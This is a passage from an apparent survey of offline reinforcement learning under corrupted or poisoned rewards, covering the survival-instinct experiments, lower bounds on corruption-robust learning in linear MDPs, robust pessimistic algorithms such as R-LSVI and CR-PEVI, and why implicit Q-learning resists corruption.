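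This protection requires a deterministic expert. If an expert makes a serious mistake 1% of the time, an imitator copies it at the same rate and still does reasonably well. For a reward-driven learner, the mistake is a supported action, so a false reward can lead it to make the mistake every time. Li and colleagues mention this case as one where imitation succeeds without any positive data bias. Good average behaviour in the data is therefore not enough, because an attacker can choose rewards that favour the worst behaviour the data contain.

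### Results with wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning, on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning, and 15 from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. They trained agents on the true rewards, and also on rewards that were all zero, random between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true ones.

The experiments compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI train a policy against the lowest value estimates that remain consistent with the data, and both are among the nine algorithms with an admissibility proof. IQL fits its values using only recorded actions, and CQL pushes down the values of other actions. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the recent past and a desired return, and it has no setting for pessimism.

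The D4RL datasets cover hopper, the two-legged walker2d, and halfcheetah. Halfcheetah is a running robot that cannot end an episode by falling. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" data contain everything recorded while training the half-trained policy, so they mix many policies. "Medium-expert" data combine the medium and expert sets. The table gives ATAC's average scores over ten training runs.

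| Dataset | Average in data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| hopper-expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
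| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The first four rows fit the theory. In hopper-medium, the score of a recorded episode is almost proportional to its length, so surviving and performing well are nearly the same thing. The robot stayed up for 457 of 1,000 steps on average in the recorded data, while a robot controlled by a policy that ATAC trained on negated rewards stayed up for 998. On the expert datasets, protection against wrong rewards does not require a length bias. On walker2d-expert, none of the five algorithms scored below 102 with any reward.

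In Meta-World, a successful episode ends when the arm reaches its goal, and a failed one times out after 500 steps. The random and negated rewards were never below zero, so a long failure yielded more false reward than a quick success, and pessimism had to outweigh that difference. ATAC and PSPI could lower their value targets to −1,000, twice the worst return possible with rewards of −1.

On a peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with negated ones. On a reaching task, ATAC succeeded 86% of the time with true rewards and at least 81% with each wrong reward, compared with 59% for imitation. But the protection was not uniform. On a pick-and-place task, PSPI's success rate fell from 47% to 14% with negated rewards. On a door-opening task, CQL's fell from 82% to 0%.

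### Results where the protection failed

The medium-replay data contain many different ways to survive. With negated rewards, ATAC lost about half its score on hopper and walker2d, although it still did better than imitation. On hopper-medium-replay, PSPI's score fell from 101.4 with true rewards to 31.0 with negated ones, and the lower score is roughly what a hopper earns by standing still. PSPI still stayed up for all 1,000 steps with the negated rewards, as the theory predicts, but the false reward determined which way of surviving it learned.

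In the halfcheetah data, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. The medium-expert set shows the clearest failure, because its full-length episodes have scores from 0 to nearly 100. ATAC fell from 91.5 to between 41.0 and 46.4 with the wrong rewards, and IQL fell from 94.8 to 37.9 with negated rewards. Imitation scored 67.9, so a designer who expected poisoned labels would have done better to ignore the rewards and copy the data.

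The Decision Transformer's score on that dataset stayed between 78.3 and 81.1 with all four kinds of reward, but not because of pessimism. Li and colleagues suggest that the method is insensitive to the labels because it does not explicitly maximise returns, which also limits what it gains from correct labels.

CQL almost completely failed on most walker2d datasets, but false rewards may not be the cause. When Li and colleagues trained with wrong rewards on hopper and walker2d, they also removed the terminal transitions, the final records in which the robot falls. They then repeated the training with true rewards and the same records removed:

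| CQL on walker2d | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| medium-replay | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| medium-expert | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| expert | 108.3 | 108.3 | 108.2 | 108.0 | 108.1 |

CQL collapsed on the first three datasets even with correct labels. Li and colleagues suspect its training becomes unstable without terminal signals. These runs are therefore weak evidence of how well CQL resists poisoned rewards.

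Removing the falls also affects some of the favourable results. On hopper data from a random policy, ATAC scored 5.6 with true rewards and 30.5 with negated ones. About half of that gain came from the removal, since ATAC scored 18.8 with true rewards and the falls removed. On hopper-medium, the removal changed ATAC's score with true rewards only from 84.8 to 88.1.

Removing the falls made sense because they were marked as terminal, so the learner would treat falling as a supported way to end the episode, with nothing after it. Under negated rewards, falling would even look attractive because it stops the losses. In Meta-World, Li and colleagues did the reverse and added a terminal mark when the arm reached the goal. The original environment runs every episode for 500 steps, and they note that its data generally have no positive bias. In both benchmarks, someone who knew the task decided which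 endings were failures and which were successes, and the protection against false rewards depends on that decision being right.

The tuning also made the results look better than one could expect under attack. For every algorithm with a pessimism setting, Li and colleagues used the true score to choose the setting separately for each dataset and kind of reward. That score is not available when all the labels are poisoned. For ATAC, the strongest pessimism setting tested performed best on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets with negated rewards, but on only 4 with true rewards.

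In a separate test, Li and colleagues measured how well the learners stay within safe data. They took 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks, and deleted every step that carried a safety cost. ATAC, trained with the true rewards, kept its total cost within the limit on 9 of the 16. On the four circling tasks, its cost was 2.8 to 6.0 times the limit, and even the best specialised methods exceeded the limit on three of them. With finite data and neural networks, pessimism does not reliably keep a policy within the support of the data.

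### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues propose a practical estimate of positive data bias. It compares the best achievable return J* with the worst true return that an algorithm reaches after training on zero, random and negated rewards:

estimated bias = J* / max( J* − worst return, 0 )

If the optimal return is 100 and the worst of the three returns is 80, the estimate is 100/20 = 5. If the worst is 20, the estimate is 100/80 = 1.25. If the worst return equals or exceeds the optimal one, the estimate is infinite. With 100 as the optimal score, ATAC's results give estimates of about 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert.

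Negated rewards are the hardest test for a learner that solves the constrained problem exactly, because maximising them leads it to the worst policy within the support. Real learners solve the problem only approximately, and other rewards can do more harm. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, ATAC scored 40.3 with negated rewards but 31.1 with random ones. If some untested reward does more harm than all three tested, which is possible, the estimate overstates the protection.

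The estimate also depends on the algorithm. On the same dataset, walker2d-medium, it is 3.7 for ATAC and 1.01 for CQL. It requires the true returns of the trained policies, so someone who has only the poisoned dataset cannot compute it. Li and colleagues leave it to future work to find a measure that does not require training.

### Earlier and later evidence

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had already found, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, that replacing all rewards on these benchmarks with zero or another constant often gave results as good as the true rewards, or better. They saw this as a problem for research on reward learning, because a method can then score well without learning the right reward. They reported that rewards do matter when the data is highly varied or comes from several tasks, which agrees with the medium-replay results. An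 earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), selected five datasets where uninformative rewards reduced performance by more than 25%: two mazes, a traffic simulation, a kitchen task and halfcheetah under a random policy.

Li and colleagues found the effect independently and learned of this work only after they had submitted their own paper. They added the theory, the negated rewards and an explanation of the effect for non-expert data. Later experiments have tried to avoid the effect. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it as the reason for collecting new data from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots, instead of relying on D4RL.

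### The limits on the attacker

The theorem assumes that the attacker can set rewards to any values in the allowed range but cannot change anything else in the dataset. An attacker who can add records could widen the support, as in the earlier example with action C. In the grid world, such an attacker could invent steps that continue after the robot has touched the lava. An attacker who can alter transitions or terminal marks could likewise make a failure look like an episode that ran to its end. In either case, the support no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

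A method that is insensitive to false rewards is also insensitive to true ones, so if the surviving behaviour in a dataset is harmful, correct labels will not fix it. Li and colleagues give social bias in the data as an example and warn that relabelling the records may not remove it.

More varied data weaken the protection that comes from staying within the data. Researchers usually want as much variety as they can get because it can improve the best policy a learner can reach with correct rewards. But each additional way to survive is also one that a false reward can lead the learner to choose. Xu and colleagues take the survival instinct as given and design attacks that reverse the apparent ranking of the policies the data support.

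## The error no offline learner can avoid

Zhang and colleagues prove two limits on algorithms designed to learn from data containing false records. First, even when the data support both good and bad behaviour and the learner knows the contamination level ε, it cannot avoid a worst-case loss of order dHε relative to the best policy, where d is the number of features and H the number of steps. Second, without good coverage of all actions, a learner that does not know ε cannot both do well on honest data and resist an attack.

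### Linear Markov decision processes

Both results concern linear Markov decision processes. A known function φ describes each state-action pair by d numbers, its features, and both the rewards and the transitions are linear in them:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ + noise

P(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′)

The learner knows φ but not the vectors θ and μ(s′). Each feature vector has length at most 1, and mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its expected undiscounted total reward over H steps.

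A problem with few states and actions is a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Then d is the number of pairs, θ is the list of their mean rewards, and the records of one pair carry no information about the reward of another. The proof of the dHε bound uses this case.

### Two environments, one dataset

In a dataset of 100,000 records spread evenly over 100 state-action pairs, each pair has about 1,000 records. With ε = 0.1%, the attacker may change 100 records, which is a tenth of the records for any one pair. Consider two environments that differ only in action B. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05, and no other action ever gives a reward. In the second, action B also gives a reward of 1, with probability 0.1.

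Data from the second environment contain about 100 ones for B. If the attacker rewrites them all as zeros, B appears never to give a reward, just as in the first environment. A learner then loses 0.05 per step if it picks A in the second environment or B in the first. A learner that picks each with equal probability loses 0.025 per step on average in either environment. No rule can lose less than 0.025 in both, because the data are the same. In general, this loss is dε/4 per step.

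The number of ones varies from sample to sample, so the budget covers all of them only about half the time. If B returned a one with probability 0.08, the budget would cover them all about 99% of the time, and the argument would hardly change.

The factor H comes from repeating the mistake. Zhang and colleagues arrange the states as a tree. In each state above the last level, half of the actions lead down the tree and half lead back to the same state. In the last level, all actions lead back to the same state. The tree is shallow enough for a policy to reach any state in about half an episode and then repeat one action until the end. With H = 20, a loss of 0.025 per step over the remaining ten steps adds up to 0.25.

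If the data are uneven, the attacker does better by choosing the least-recorded pair, which makes up at most 1/d of the data. In the published proof, this pair can come from anywhere in the tree, but a policy can collect its reward repeatedly only if the action leads back to the same state. At least half of all pairs have such an action, so restricting the choice to them changes the bound's constant but not its order.

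### Clean states and more data do not help

This attack changes only rewards, so verifying the states, actions and transitions would not stop it. The attacker does not need to see the sample either, because the plan "turn every 1 for B into a 0" requires knowing only which pair is rare, and that follows from how the data are collected.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help either. With 10 million records, B has 100,000, about 10,000 of them labelled 1, and the attacker may change 10,000 records. Sampling error is smaller, but the attacker can still make the two environments indistinguishable. The bound also holds if the learner chooses how to collect the data without knowing the environment. Its best option against this attack is to spread the records evenly, which the example already assumes.

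More data help if the total corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. Ye and colleagues adapt the construction to their measure of total corruption, ζ, and show that a loss of order dζ/n is unavoidable with n episodes, even when the learner knows ζ and the data cover all features well. If ζ stays fixed while n grows, this loss goes to zero. A permanent error therefore requires an attacker who controls a constant share of the records, such as a group that supplies 1% of all ratings however many there are.

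*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound of the same order, dHε, for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Why the number of features matters

With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 pairs instead of 100, spreading the data evenly still gives each pair only 0.1% of it, so the attacker can rewrite every record of B. Then dHε equals H, the largest possible total reward, so a guarantee that the error is at most dHε is trivial. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε, which is 100 features at 1% contamination.

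Estimating an average does not have this problem. For the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution whose coordinates are independent with variance 1, the best possible error is of order ε + √(d/N), as *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) recounts. With enough data, the error is of order ε in any dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane note that most natural ways of extending the median to many dimensions do worse, with an error of at least order ε√d.

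The two cases differ because each draw from the normal distribution measures all d coordinates, while each record in the tree measures the reward of only one pair. If 100 of 100,000 draws are false, 0.1% of the measurements of each coordinate are false. In the tree, the learner has 100 separate estimation tasks with about 1,000 records each, and the attacker can put all the false records into one of them.

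Additional structure can weaken the dependence on d. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions. If the data cover the best policy, the part of its bound due to corruption is of order H³√(κsε), which depends on s instead of d. Here κ measures coverage much as C^π does. The bound holds even when there are more features than records, but the method requires a lot of computation.

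This does not contradict the lower bound. In the tree, every feature affects the transitions, so s = d. Because each record concerns a single pair, κ can also be as large as d. Sparsity helps most when one record carries information about many features, as in mean estimation.

The survival-instinct results of Li and colleagues are also compatible with the bound. The bound implies that no algorithm is safe on every dataset, but it still allows a particular dataset to be safe against any reward.

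### When the learner does not know ε

Knowing ε does not remove the loss in the tree, but not knowing it creates a further problem. Suppose that a dataset holds 10,000 records of two actions. The rare action has 1,000 records, all with reward 1, and the common action has 9,000 with an average of 0.5. There are two ways to explain these data:

| | Rare action's true mean | Common action's true mean | Loss from choosing the rare action | Loss from choosing the common action |
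|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records are honest | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The attacker rewrote all 1,000 rewards of the rare action | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Here the rare action's share of the data, p, and the contamination level are both 0.1. Any learner whose suboptimality on honest data goes to zero as the dataset grows must choose the rare action once it has enough records, because the data may be honest and that action would then be the best one. If the data are poisoned, the learner receives the same records, so it makes the same choice and loses 0.5.

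The published theorem covers every ε up to 1/2 and guarantees a loss of at least 0.5 with probability at least 1/4. The probability is below 1 partly because the rare action sometimes has more than εN records, too many for the attacker to rewrite.

This argument applies to ordinary pessimism too. With the penalties used earlier (k = 2 and δ = 0.05), the rare action scores 0.95 and the common one 0.48.

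Even a learner that is given the attacker's budget cannot avoid this error, because it still cannot determine whether an attack occurred. A learner that always assumes ε = 0.1 picks the common action and, if the data are unpoisoned, loses 0.5 per choice, however many records there are. The designer therefore has to choose ε by judging the attacker from information outside the data.

In the poisoned case, the best action makes up 90% of the records, so its coverage coefficient is only 1.1. Single-policy coverage is therefore not enough here, although it is enough for a good guarantee on honest data.

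Better coverage of the rare action reduces the harm. If that action makes up a share p of the data, the proof uses true means of 0.5 + ε/(2p) and 0.5 − ε/(2p) for it, and the loss is ε/(2p). When both actions have half the data and ε is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that when the data cover all features well, a learner can keep its error proportional to ε without a penalty that depends on ε, if its regression method does not need ε either. Full coverage in this sense requires the rarest action's share to be well above ε, so having some records of every action is not enough.

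### A good estimate without a known error

Statisticians often don't need to know ε when they only want an estimate. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, run an existing robust method several times, each time assuming a different contamination level. Each run gives an estimate and an error radius that is valid if the assumed level is at least the true level. They then choose the smallest level whose estimate is consistent with the estimate from every higher level, where two estimates are consistent if the distance between them is at most the sum of their radii. The chosen estimate's error is at most about three times the error guaranteed at the correct level.

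The procedure returns an estimate but not the size of its error, and a pessimistic learner needs both. In the two-action example, 1 is a reasonable estimate for the rare action because it is correct if the data are clean, and no estimate could be reliable if they are poisoned. But the learner cannot work out whether to trust it more than the estimate of 0.5 for the common action.

Work on confidence intervals shows how much harder it is to know the error. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proves that, for the mean of a normal distribution, a valid interval must be exponentially wider when ε is unknown. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend this to d dimensions. If the designer knows only that ε is at most 5%, the smallest possible width is of order

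1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε)

compared with √(d/n) + ε when ε is known. The wider interval is necessary even if all the data happen to be honest. With one dimension and 10,000 honest records, the two expressions are about 0.33 and 0.01, leaving out constants. Halving the 0.33 would take 10¹⁶ records.

Normally distributed rewards are a favourable case, because tampering can distort their known shape. Rewards of 0 or 1 provide no such evidence, because an uncorrupted source could also have produced the altered zeros and ones. A lower confidence bound that must hold at every contamination level up to 5% therefore has to allow for the full 5%. For a rare action, it has to allow for a much higher contamination rate among that action's rewards.

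Jain and colleagues also found a case where estimation fails. If both ε and the spread of the honest data are unknown, a dataset of nine tenths zeros and one tenth large values has two explanations. Either the large values are real, or all the honest values are zero and the attacker wrote the large ones. The two estimates differ by a tenth of the large value, and this difference can be arbitrarily large.

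### Why an online learner can escape

The two-action proof works because the rare action makes up only 10% of the data and the learner cannot change that. An online learner can try both actions equally often. If the attacker may still corrupt 10% of all records, at most 20% of the rare action's records can be false. If that action's true reward is always 0, its average reward then appears to be at most 0.2, while the common action's still appears to be 0.5. The attacker can narrow the gap from 0.5 to 0.3 but cannot reverse it, even by splitting the corrupted records between the two actions, so the learner chooses correctly without knowing ε.

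A few new trials would not be enough if the attacker could corrupt all of them. An attacker with a 10% budget can close the gap until the rare action's share rises above 20%.

In problems with many steps, a learner must first reach the states where it needs more data. Zhang and colleagues cite their earlier online algorithm, which tolerates a constant, unknown ε and finds a policy with suboptimality of order √(κε), but only when given an exploration policy that covers the relevant states. Without such a policy, the best method they knew of tolerated a corrupted fraction of about 1/√T over T episodes. The best known lower bound for the online case was of order Hε, with no factor d, and they did not know whether any algorithm could attain it.

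*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a later online method in which the designer sets a tolerance in advance when the total corruption is unknown. The guarantee holds for corruption up to that tolerance, but the bound depends on the full tolerance even if the actual corruption is smaller. Beyond the tolerance, only the trivial bound remains. For offline learning, Ye and colleagues list unknown corruption as an open problem. The two-action proof implies that any solution must assume better coverage, a weaker attacker or more information about the records.

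### Knowing who supplied each record

One kind of extra information that helps is knowing which source each record came from. In *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume that the learner knows this, that m sources supply the data, and that a fraction α of them may send anything while the rest are honest. For each state-action pair, the learner computes every source's average and a confidence interval around it, finds the largest group of sources whose intervals all share a point, and averages over that group. It also caps the weight of the largest batches so that a dishonest source cannot dominate by sending more records.

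If every source supplies n records of a pair, the error in its estimated mean is of order

(1/√n) · (1/√m + α√log m)

for rewards with a fixed amount of noise. This goes to zero as n grows, even if α stays the same. Honest sources agree more and more closely, and a false source has to agree with them too or drop out of the group. In the two-action example, suppose that 100 sources had each supplied ten of the rare action's records and that ten sources were false. If the action never pays, 90 sources report an average of 0, and the false ones can raise the overall average only to 0.1.

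Corruption causes the corresponding offline learner no permanent error on pairs that enough sources have recorded. The learner treats an action as unrecorded unless at least 2αm + 1 sources have tried it, which is 21 in this example. A large amount of data from a few honest hospitals therefore does not make up for a lack of data from the others, and Chen and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. The method also takes α as an input, so the designer must still assume a limit on the attacker's share, now counted in sources. An attacker who can register many accounts can exceed that limit without falsifying more records.

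## Pessimism that allows for corrupted records

A designer who specifies a contamination level ε can enlarge the penalties to account for false records as well as scarce ones. Zhang and colleagues do this with robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI), a version of pessimistic value iteration for linear Markov decision processes. Unlike the ordinary version, R-LSVI uses a regression that tolerates some false records and a penalty that can depend on ε.

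### The algorithm

R-LSVI takes N records and a penalty Γ(s, a), and works backwards from the last step H.

1. Split the records at random into H equal subsets, one for each step.
2. Set the value of every state after step H to zero.
3. At step h, give each record in that step's subset the target r + V̂(s′), where V̂ is the value estimate for step h + 1. Fit weights ŵ that predict these targets from the features φ(s, a), using robust regression.
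4. Set Q̂(s, a) = φ(s, a)·ŵ − Γ(s, a), and cut it off below 0 and above H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay.
5. In each state choose the action with the highest Q̂, and pass that maximum back as V̂(s) for the step before.

The split in line 1 keeps the value estimate for step h + 1 independent of the records used at step h. This tightens the bounds, but practical versions can leave out the split.

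In line 3, a single record with an enormous reward could make ordinary least squares arbitrarily wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume a regression method from robust statistics whose error stays bounded when an attacker replaces a fraction ε of the records. Such a method limits the influence of outliers, but it cannot detect a false reward that looks like an honest one. In the two-action dataset, where the attacker turned 100 of B's 120 zeros into ones, B's fitted value is still about 0.9, so the penalty has to make up for the remaining error.

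### Full and partial coverage

If the data cover every direction of the feature space, R-LSVI needs no penalty at all. Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data distribution. With one feature per state-action pair, ξ is simply the share of the rarest pair. For Γ = 0, Zhang and colleagues bound the loss against the best policy by a sampling term that vanishes with more data, plus a term of order

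(σ + H) H² ε/ξ

where σ is the size of the noise in the rewards. The learner needs to know neither ε nor ξ if its regression method doesn't. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the best case is an error of order H³dε, which exceeds the unavoidable dHε only by factors of H. The ratio ε/ξ is the local contamination of the rarest pair.

Partial coverage requires the data to represent only the comparison policy. κ measures this coverage, and for separate state-action pairs it is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient C^π. R-LSVI now needs a penalty, and the designer has to supply ε or an upper bound on it. Corruption contributes error of order H²d√(κε).

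The proof follows the argument for honest data. Zhang and colleagues show that with high probability the penalty exceeds the error of every estimate, whatever the attacker did with the εN records. The loss relative to any covered comparison policy is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along that policy's path, so corrupting pairs far from the path does little harm.

The error grows with √ε, which is 10% when ε = 1%, so halving the error requires cutting the number of false records to a quarter. The lower bound grows only in proportion to ε. Zhang and colleagues leave this gap open and expect that closing it will take a tighter penalty.

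### Two penalties for false records

Zhang and colleagues compare their penalty with one from earlier work on online learning. Leaving out constants and the terms for sampling error, the two are

earlier penalty: Hε · √( φᵀΛ⁻²φ )

R-LSVI penalty: H√ε · √( φᵀΛ⁻¹φ )

where Λ is the average of φφᵀ over the records, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. With separate state-action pairs they become Hε/ν and H√(ε/ν), where ν is the pair's share of the data. The earlier penalty is smaller whenever ν is larger than ε. It also has a plain meaning: ε/ν is the most by which the attacker can move the pair's average if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

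Adding either penalty to the ordinary penalty corrects the choice in the two-action example, where H = 1, ε = 1%, and actions A and B account for 98% and 2% of the records.

| After the attack | A (true mean 0.6) | B (true mean 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded reward | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Score with the penalty for scarce records only | 0.585 | 0.795 |
| Extra penalty ε/ν | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Score with ε/ν added | 0.575 | 0.295 |
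| Extra penalty √(ε/ν) | 0.101 | 0.707 |
| Score with √(ε/ν) added | 0.484 | 0.088 |

The learner picks A again and earns 0.6 per choice instead of 0.4. The extra penalty also keeps it from picking action C, which nobody had taken until an attacker invented 14 records of it with reward 1. Those records are 0.14% of the data, so even with ε set to only 0.2%, the penalty ε/ν is about 1.4, more than any reward.

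If B's mean really is 0.9 and nobody has corrupted the data, the same records produce the same scores, so the learner picks A and loses 0.3 per choice. Collecting more records in the same proportions would not help, because the penalty of 0.5 depends on B's share of the data, not on its number of records. Increasing B's share would help. If B had 400 of the 10,000 records, still with an uncorrupted average of 0.9, its total penalty would fall to 0.324 and its score would be 0.576, slightly above A's 0.574.

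The designer has some room for error in choosing ε. With the ε/ν penalty, any ε above about 0.43% stops the attack, which used 1%. Below that value, the learner picks B. If ε is set too high, the penalty outweighs the recorded rewards, and the learner in this example chooses the most common action, much as an imitator would.

When records share features, the choice between the penalties is harder. A false reward on one record shifts the estimate for other states and actions with overlapping features. The earlier penalty allows for all εN false records to lie in the most damaging direction, even if the data contain hardly any records there. The R-LSVI penalty takes into account that only a few records can be false in a direction that has few records.

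Zhang and colleagues compared the two penalties in a simulation with three features, a million records and ε = 1%, where an attacker could change rewards and next states within bounds. With good coverage, the earlier penalty was close to the largest error the attacker could cause. As the variance in one direction shrank towards zero, this penalty rose far above that error, and its upper limit grows with the number of records. The R-LSVI penalty was looser with good coverage but stayed bounded as the variance shrank.

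### Giving unusual records less weight

Ye and colleagues remove the square root by changing the regression instead. Record i receives the weight 1/σᵢ², with

σᵢ² = max( 1, uᵢ/α )

Here uᵢ measures how unusual the record's state and action are compared with the rest of the dataset, and α is a setting. In a linear model, uᵢ is at most √(φᵢᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ), where Λ is now the weighted sum of φφᵀ over all records. The uncertainties and the weights depend on each other, so the algorithm starts with every σᵢ equal to 1 and recalculates both until no σᵢ² grows by more than a factor of two.

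The weights help because a record in a thinly covered direction strongly influences the fit, so a false value there does the most damage. In unweighted regression, a total corruption of ζ widens the margin of error to about √(ζ + log 𝒩), where 𝒩 measures the size of the class of value functions. With weights, the margin is about αζ + √(log 𝒩). If the designer sets α in inverse proportion to ζ, the margin no longer grows with ζ.

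The full algorithm, CR-PEVI, works backwards like R-LSVI, fits the values with these weights, subtracts a penalty based on the same uncertainty and acts greedily. Over n episodes, corruption adds an error of order ζ/n times a coverage coefficient. With d features and good coverage, this is dζ/n, which matches the lower bound. With partial coverage, the coefficient depends on the weights themselves, and Ye and colleagues can remove them from the bound only by assuming that the data explore all directions well.

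In a bandit, the weights don't change the estimates. All records of B are equally unusual, so they get equal weights and their average remains 0.9. The protection comes from the penalty, whose corruption part is on the order of ζ/n(B), or 100/200 = 0.5. Reweighting improves the estimates only when records of one state and action also affect the estimates for others.

The theory requires ζ. Ye and colleagues also suggest setting α near 1/√n, which keeps the error at the same order as without corruption if ζ is at most of order √n. An attacker who controls a constant fraction of the records exceeds that limit once n is large enough. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues tune α like any other hyperparameter.

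Their practical version, UWMSG, builds on MSG, which trains a group of Q-networks and ranks actions by a lower confidence bound computed from the networks' disagreement. UWMSG also uses the disagreement among ten networks to set the weights. The table gives average returns (not normalised scores) after two attacks on the rewards, one random and one that Ye and colleagues label adversarial.

| | MSG, random | UWMSG, random | MSG, adversarial | UWMSG, adversarial |
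|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah | 4,340 | 7,300 | 243 | 1,017 |
| walker2d | 539 | 2,190 | 606 | 1,433 |
| hopper | 1,600 | 2,021 | 651 | 751 |

The weights help in every row, but on halfcheetah the return with weights is still 86% lower under the adversarial attack than under the random one. Random corruption was a weak test there, because SAC-N, an ensemble method with ordinary pessimism, had a return of 7,358 under random reward corruption without any weights. Its return under the adversarial attack was −56.

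### When features outnumber records

R-LSVI subtracts a separate penalty at every state and action. Tran and colleagues show that this goes wrong when the features outnumber the records and only s of the d features matter. Because the relevant features are unknown, a safe penalty has to be based on the worst set of 2s features at each state and action. That set differs from state to state, even though the true set is always the same.

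In their example, every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Any fixed set of 2s features contains s ones on average, but if d is large, almost every state has some set of 2s features that are all ones. The average squared penalty then exceeds the average for the best fixed set by about s/λ. The regularising constant λ usually shrinks like 1/√N, so this excess grows with the dataset. The example is better as an illustration of the problem than as a measure of its size, because the larger average is only about twice the smaller one.

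R-LSVI needs a penalty at every point because it chooses its policy after estimating the values. The policy favours whichever actions the estimates overrate, so an overestimate at any point can make the policy worse. Tran and colleagues avoid this with an actor-critic method, which fixes a policy first and then evaluates it. The critic picks the value estimate that is lowest at the starting state among those that use at most s features and stay within a stated distance of a robust regression. The actor then shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated values, and the two steps repeat. Only the current policy's value at the starting state has to be pessimistic. ATAC and PSPI, from the survival-instinct experiments, take a similar approach.

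The method's error of order H³√(κsε) requires a regression method that is intractable in general. With a fast regression method, the order becomes H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4). At ε = 1%, this replaces a factor of 0.10 with one of 0.32. Even with fast regression, nobody has a fast way to solve the critic's problem with the limit of s features, and dropping the limit brings back a factor of √d. Under full coverage, both the value-iteration and actor-critic versions run in polynomial time and need no penalty, with an error of order H³s√ε/ξ.

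### Why implicit Q-learning holds up comparatively well

Neural networks have no feature matrix for calculating these penalties exactly, so work on deep learners has relied more on experiments. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) corrupted 30% of the records in the medium-replay datasets for halfcheetah, walker2d and hopper, attacking states, actions, rewards and next states separately. EDAC and MSG, which rely on ordinary pessimism across an ensemble, lost more than 60% of their uncorrupted scores on average under random corruption. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) lost 31%, and plain imitation lost 0.4%, though its uncorrupted score was much lower to begin with.

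IQL estimates values from recorded actions only, and then imitates those actions with weights that favour the better ones. Its ideal policy is proportional to

π_D(a|s) · exp( β A(s, a) )

where A(s, a) is the estimated advantage of the action over the state's average quality and β is a setting. In their ablations, Yang and colleagues trace most of IQL's resilience to this weighted imitation. The formula has the same shape as the best policy under a KL penalty, so a rare action again needs a large estimated advantage before the policy takes it often.

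In the two-action example, B appears better than A by 0.3 after the attack. With β = 3, IQL's ideal policy raises B's probability only from 2% to about 5% and loses 0.01 in reward per choice. With β above 13, the policy would choose B more often than A. If B is actually better by 0.3, the policy with β = 3 chooses it only 5% of the time and loses almost 0.29 per choice.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound. Apart from imitation errors, the value of IQL's policy falls by at most

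( 2R/(1 − γ)² ) · √( Mζ/N )

because of corruption, where R is the largest reward, M measures coverage and ζ is the total corruption in their definition. This term vanishes only if ζ grows more slowly than N, so it does not for a constant fraction of false records. It is also loose. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 20,000R, while no policy's value can exceed 100R. The bound therefore says nothing unless ζ/N is below about 0.000025, and it compares IQL on corrupted data with IQL on clean data, not with the best policy. The experiments are the better evidence for IQL.

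### What Robust IQL adds

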